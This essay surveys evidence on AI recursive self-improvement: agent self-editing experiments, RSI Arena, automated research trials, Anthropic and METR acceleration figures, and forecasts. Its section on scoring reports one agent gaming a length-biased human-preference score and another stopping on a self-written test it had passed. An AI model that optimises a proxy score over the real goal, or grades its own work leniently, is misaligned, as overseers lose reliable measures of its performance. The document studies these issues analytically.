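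Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison that bears directly on Good's premise that better machines will also be better designers. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, however good the later agents became. Scores in that version rose at first and then levelled off, while the self-editing version continued to improve. The improved agents were evidently better at improving agents. This happened within the single skill of programming, where it is most likely because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task.

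The language model's parameters, the rules for choosing parents, the rules for the archive, and the tests all stayed fixed. A defender of the limits claim can argue that the search only found better ways to use what the model had learned in pretraining. The jump with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with that, since a new harness tripled the model's score without any change to the model.

Several successors remove some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, so a mediocre agent can survive if its descendants are excellent. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making changes, and the gains extend across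 subjects.

Even so, the underlying model often remains fixed. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that a self-improving harness raised the share of tasks completed on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from 37.8 to 42.7 per cent without changing the models' parameters. On a second benchmark, the gain was only 1.5 points.

### Ten agents train ten assistants

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten agents train a language model. Each agent ran on a different company's model, and all started from the same NVIDIA base model with about 30 billion parameters. A base model continues a text instead of answering questions. This one had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so it did not stop when an answer was complete.

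Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours on GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) and $300 to run its own underlying model. Its instructions were to train the strongest model it could. People did not choose the data, write the training code or name a target benchmark.

All ten agents began by training the model on public collections of instructions and good answers. Six then trained it on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Some generated extra data. GLM-5.3, for example, produced answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones. The agents spent much of their time on memory errors, full disks and queues for the shared computers. After seven hours of failures with a standard training program, GLM-5.3 wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast.

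Huang and colleagues compared the results with the assistant that NVIDIA's own staff had made from the same base model. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap the agent had closed:

100 × (agent's model − base model) ÷ (NVIDIA's assistant − base model)

If the base model scores 20, NVIDIA's assistant 60 and the agent's model 50, the agent has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent across the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's assistant led the base model by more than 10 points. On four others, the gap was too small for this measure to be informative.

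People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The ratings below adjust for length and formatting. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64 per cent of votes.

| Agent | GPU-hours used | Median gap closed | Voters' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
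| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| NVIDIA's assistant | n/a | 100% | 1,094 |

Astra's model matched NVIDIA's in these style-adjusted ratings, but NVIDIA's led by 1,182 to 1,161 without the adjustment. NVIDIA's model also ran with its reasoning mode off. The amount of computing power an agent used had almost no relation to its results, although each agent ran only once, which makes it hard to separate skill from luck.

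In a second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten narrowed the ratings gap with NVIDIA's assistant. Benchmark scores hardly changed overall, but Astra's median rose to 87 per cent.

These agents completed, at least passably, a whole task that until recently needed a team of engineers. But NVIDIA had already done the pretraining, where most of a model's breadth comes from, and the agents mostly followed published recipes. People also ran the computers and had to step in when the agents' jobs reserved so much memory that they blocked one another. Above all, the agents trained a separate, smaller model and left the models they ran on unchanged. To support the stronger successor claim, an agent would have to produce a model better than itself at this work. Other researchers are trying to improve such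 agents for that purpose, as in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

### Two rejected papers

Published recipes are little help with a question nobody has answered. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data.

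Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, GPU time for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering work, which included searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting their papers. Both graders thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the graders' own early approaches. But the agents handled difficulties with those ideas poorly, testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and giving up on them quickly.

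The agent working on the data question considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". He and the other grader, David Africa, also found the papers very hard to read.

The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, such as the hand-picked data. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

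Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real set of changing data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the scores were not close, and the team released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can check their judgement. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models than the two tested, and the results do not show how the newer models would do.

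### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, covers newer models and separates judgement from engineering. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results for a given problem. The model describes an experiment in words instead of writing code, a second model carries it out and reports back, and the first model decides what to try next. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining, and each allows 40 hours on one GPU.

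Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn express the results as a compute multiplier:

GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

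The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final scores have doubled only about every fifteen months and show no sign of accelerating. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it has been slower.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used a language model to sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was absent from the existing literature. Neither did a further 1,600 or so experiments from the best runs, nor the submissions from human experts. About 72 per cent of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a standard one, and 8 per cent changed a known component. The tasks evidently reward skilful recombination, so they can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

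Opus 5.5's result and the two rejected papers are compatible. A TasteVal researcher gets a well-defined problem and can see a score after every experiment. Kirgis's agents had only a question and had to decide what would count as an answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was measured against had been able to see their scores. But the drop is roughly what one would expect if these systems depend heavily on a clear measure of success.

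### Who writes the score

This dependence is behind the main objection to all these experiments, that software only optimises a score that people wrote. The score came from classifying photographs for Zoph and Le's controller and from solving programming problems for the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user usually supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator.

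Writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort in a project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical projects in which experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

RSI Arena shows what can happen when a score leaves something out. Its instructions did not mention safety, and three of the ten models helped more with harmful requests than the base model did. Voters in the first stage preferred the longer answer 72 per cent of the time. One agent concluded from its feedback that length was "the only lever", so it rewrote its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies.

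However, people can use a score to find a good design without describing that design in the score. The score in Dawkins's *Hamlet* program contained the answer, but the scores of 57 Atari games contain no learning rule, and nobody at DeepMind knew in advance what the extra predictions would mean. People can therefore write such a score without specifying what makes a system general. The objection is stronger as a practical point, because software designs well only where somebody can write a good score, and a system could satisfy any score yet written for generality by becoming good at a particular family of tests.

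Software can also write tests, but so far with uneven results. In RSI Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written itself. The model had closed only 41 per cent of the gap to NVIDIA's model. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its test questions from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. The newer Opus 5 more often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test.

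To answer the objection, an experiment would also have to let the software choose how to measure success. People would give it only a broad aim, such as building a system that can learn unfamiliar kinds of work, and the software would choose its own problems, data and measures of progress. People would still have to check the result, but they could do so once, at the end, and keep the score from the software so that it could not guide the search. Somebody outside the project would choose the final tasks from families that appear in neither the instructions nor the training data.

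A test of the successor claim would also require each system to train its own replacement, including the pretraining, and each replacement to design the next. The control, modeled on Zhang and colleagues' comparison, would be a parallel run with the same computing power in which the original system designs every generation. If the run with new designers pulled ahead of the control over several generations, and did so again when researchers repeated the experiment, the systems would be getting better at design. Huang and colleagues likewise call for repeated runs, other base models and rounds in which the improved models do the research.

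RSI Arena can't settle the origin claim, because its agents run on general models that learned from human writing, including papers on how to train models. If one of these agents built a general successor, a defender of the claim could say that the successor's generality originally came from people. A search that begins with empty programs and random changes would avoid this problem, because it starts with no general ability. So far, such searches have found small networks that can tell one kind of object from another, and nobody knows how much more computing power it would take to find anything general.

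## What reports from inside AI companies show

In RSI Arena, agents trained a small assistant but did not change the models they ran on. Staff at AI companies use models to help build the next flagship model, so these companies have the most direct evidence on the successor claim, though they also decide how much of it to publish.

Their figures measure four things: how much of the code AI writes, how much of the research it leads, how fast new models improve, and how much work AI can finish without human help (its autonomy). A high value on one does not imply a high value on another. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all machine code for decades without leading any research. A company could let AI lead most of its tasks but hardly speed up if those tasks were easy or if human decisions took most of the time. It could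 also double its speed without letting AI lead anything, by giving every researcher a fast assistant. Autonomous work can also be bad, like the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote.

### Code written by Claude

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code. The figure counts production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the tracing misses some lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

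The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the extra code did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years.

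Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. Thomas Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. The answer depends on how much of research is coding. In one common economic model, if coding accounts for a share α of the work, then

gain in research output = 8^α

Output rises by a factor of 1.5 if coding is a fifth of the work, 2 if it is a third, and 2.8 if it is half. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard model he considered. He assumed that today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

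Staff give much higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such gains.

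Even if the estimate of 12 times is accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or 54 per cent of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because engineers can't keep up with the amount of code they now have to review.

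### Research led by Claude

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's measured AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" refers to an automation level that Anthropic labels AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the models overrated Claude equally in both months, the percentages are too high, but the steep rise is still real.

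The figure does not measure how much the work mattered. For example, Claude could lead 26 of 100 tasks, all of them routine tests, while people made the one decision that determined how good the next model would be.

Anthropic's June report gives some idea of which research tasks Claude does well. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure speed-ups of real training runs, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

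A less restricted test concerned an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

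Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the session up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The best model of November 2025 had scored 51 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. In an equal mix of good and bad choices, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42 per cent of the time. The test is better evidence that the models are improving than that Claude's judgement equals a researcher's.

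### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures had no outside check until METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

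METR's work with Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, figures on spending on agents, and documents about research that AI did by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

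METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. When models improve at a steady pace, their scores rise over time in a nearly straight line. Since October 2025 that line has been 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

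An estimate like this depends on where one puts the bend in the line. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's earlier analysis of Mythos Preview. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because a single big jump dominated the very short line after the bend.

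Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what the leaders have worked out. The drop to 1.4 fits this explanation, but it might also mean that Anthropic's rivals get less help from AI.

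As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. But METR also had scores for three internal models that finished training between July and October, and these scores continue the steeper trend. They help explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, though, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

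### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted.

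The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is consistent with METR's conclusion about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. It is harder to reconcile with the 80 per cent figure, though Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

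Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 by debating benchmarks and slopes, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

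Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods, but less convincing for summary figures, such as the share of progress that came from AI's own ideas, because these would give a competitor little to copy.

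Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So the pace of improvement roughly doubled while people still made the key contributions. This supports the weaker form of the successor claim, in which models help people build better models, but not the stronger form, in which a model designs its own successor.

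### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have at each level of risk, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions in the July 2026 version. Overall progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

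Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

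In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. METR's result six weeks later does not refute this, since its confidence interval starts at 1.5 and it had newer models to include. The two also use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 15 points a year in METR's baseline period and now rises by 29, the ratio is 1.9. If the fastest earlier rate was 18 points a year, the ratio is 1.6.

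Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands in relation to the policy.

### OpenAI's research intern

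In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to have a system that can advance deep learning research itself by March 2028.

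OpenAI's data suggest less autonomy than one would expect from an intern that handles tasks of a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80 per cent. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messy, and that the gap between the two is growing.

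Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the particular codebase may need only a tenth of that. A two-hour benchmark task could therefore take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges this, but a factor of ten does not explain all of a 33-fold or 41-fold gap.

Naam's figures are good evidence against the idea that current systems can take over research for days at a time. They are weaker evidence against a doubling of pace, because an unreliable agent can still save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her four hours. If half of the attempts fail and she spends half an hour checking each of the ten, she gets 20 hours of work for 5 hours of checking. The saving shrinks if failures are hard to spot, and disappears if checking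 a task takes half as long as doing it. Naam's data concern autonomy and METR's estimate concerns the speed of capability gains, so both can be right.

On 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reached High if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, Critical, required fully automated AI research. One sign would be a sustained period in which a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If the November rating used similar definitions, OpenAI was claiming that the model was a strong assistant, much like what METR found at Anthropic, and not that it could design its own successor.

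### Whether the loop can sustain itself

RAND, an American research institute, reached the same conclusion in October. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies use models internally for months before the public hears of them, so this finding may not hold for undisclosed systems. But METR saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models and still described people as making the most important contributions.

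AI could double a company's pace once without speeding it up any further. Recursive self-improvement requires each gain to help produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced on METR's website in July 2026, models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Suppose each new model doubles the available labour, but the total research effort rises by only 40 per cent because computing power for experiments stays the same. Progress will then accelerate only if each model needs less than 40 per cent more effort than the one before.

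Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour. The evidence on the second stage is less clear. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments. This is evidence against economists who expected such a shortage to limit progress almost immediately, though it could still do so later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, and progress would then depend on continued growth in computing power.

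On the third stage, Davidson notes that recent progress accelerated partly because it was easier than expected, for example because reinforcement learning worked so well. That makes the stage look stronger, but such a gain may not repeat. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

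### What people still supply

Of the five inputs, the task is the one that people most clearly still provide. OpenAI's staff set its research priorities, and Anthropic says that people supply the goal while Claude can often work out the method. Anthropic thinks people's main remaining advantage is in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It argues that progress could keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires this judgement, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

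The environment for pretraining is still mostly human writing, though software now generates some of the practice tasks that follow. Anthropic notes that all current frontier models have the same starting structure, the transformer, which people invented. It acknowledges that going beyond today's models might take another idea of that kind. Models help test changes to the learning rule and write its code, but if METR is right about the most important contributions to training, people still make the most important decisions about it.

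People set the main measures of success, but Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, judges whether its own programming sessions succeeded, and rates how much research it leads. By its own judgment, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of the most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. When judging its code, Claude may overlook the same kinds of mistakes it overlooked when writing it. Anthropic could measure this by having people grade a random sample of the same sessions without seeing Claude's verdicts.

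Defenders of the origin claim can point out that people still make substantial contributions, supplying the goals, the architecture and most of the important ideas in training. Yet much of what staff at these companies now do, such as deciding which experiments get computing power, guides a search without specifying what would make a model general. Choosing the architecture and pretraining task comes closer to specifying that, and the companies have published the least about AI's contribution to these choices.

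Sarma and colleagues find that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. The last would bear most directly on the successor claim. To measure it, a company could record whether a person or a model proposed each change to its training recipe, then retrain small models without AI's changes and measure how much worse they are.

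## What researchers and forecasters expect

Companies publish too little for outsiders to measure how much AI already does to design its successors, so many people look to expert opinion. A survey is direct evidence only of what its respondents believe. Its value as evidence about machines depends on what the respondents knew when they answered and how often people like them have been right before.

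### Doubts about scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The report brought together 24 experienced researchers, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. When asked how likely scaling up current AI approaches is to produce AGI, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. He adds that 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies.

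The question covered all current approaches, including language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses that the 24 researchers saw in them. The systems struggled to plan far ahead, could not learn continuously, reasoned poorly about causes, and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have.

This result only partly supports the limits claim. Someone could have answered "unlikely" and still reject that claim because they expect a new kind of network to become general by training in a rich environment. The result has no bearing on the origin claim, because the question did not cover who would supply whatever is missing.

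"Current approaches" can mean several things, too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model works on a problem, and harnesses. All four existed in March 2025. A respondent who took the phrase to mean only larger pretraining runs could have been right about those and still been surprised by the next year's models.

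The respondents answered well before 2026 results such as the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, which requires planning. Some of them might answer differently now, although deployed models still do not learn continuously.

### A panel's date for AGI

A later survey asked when AGI would arrive rather than how. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people whose predictions were unusually accurate in earlier contests.

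The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
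- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability of it happening. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. Combining the experts' median answers gives a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), rising to 50 per cent by about 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

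The forecast is relevant to the claim about limits, because a system that met the definition would be competent across a huge range of work. But the definition is so demanding that a panelist who gives a late date does not necessarily expect machines to remain narrow until then. A system that outperformed the best lawyers, engineers and accountants would not meet the definition if it fell short in one occupation, or if it cost six times as much as a person. So a panelist might expect such a system in 2032 and still answer 2050.

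The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it has arrived should answer 2040. After criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected how it had reported an earlier question of this kind in *Introducing LEAP*.

### Two groups on automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

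The interviews do not show that 80 per cent of AI researchers expect recursive improvement soon, because the sample is small and people can call a risk severe for its consequences even if they think it unlikely. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use, which would leave the public with less and less of the relevant evidence.

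The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, makes a much more definite forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

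Their biggest reason was METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. They infer from this that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They estimate a date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
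| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on data from one company. The February date calls for particular caution because it relies only on the matching runs, which were unusual from the start and may be unusual in other ways as well. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had a chance of under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive version of the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

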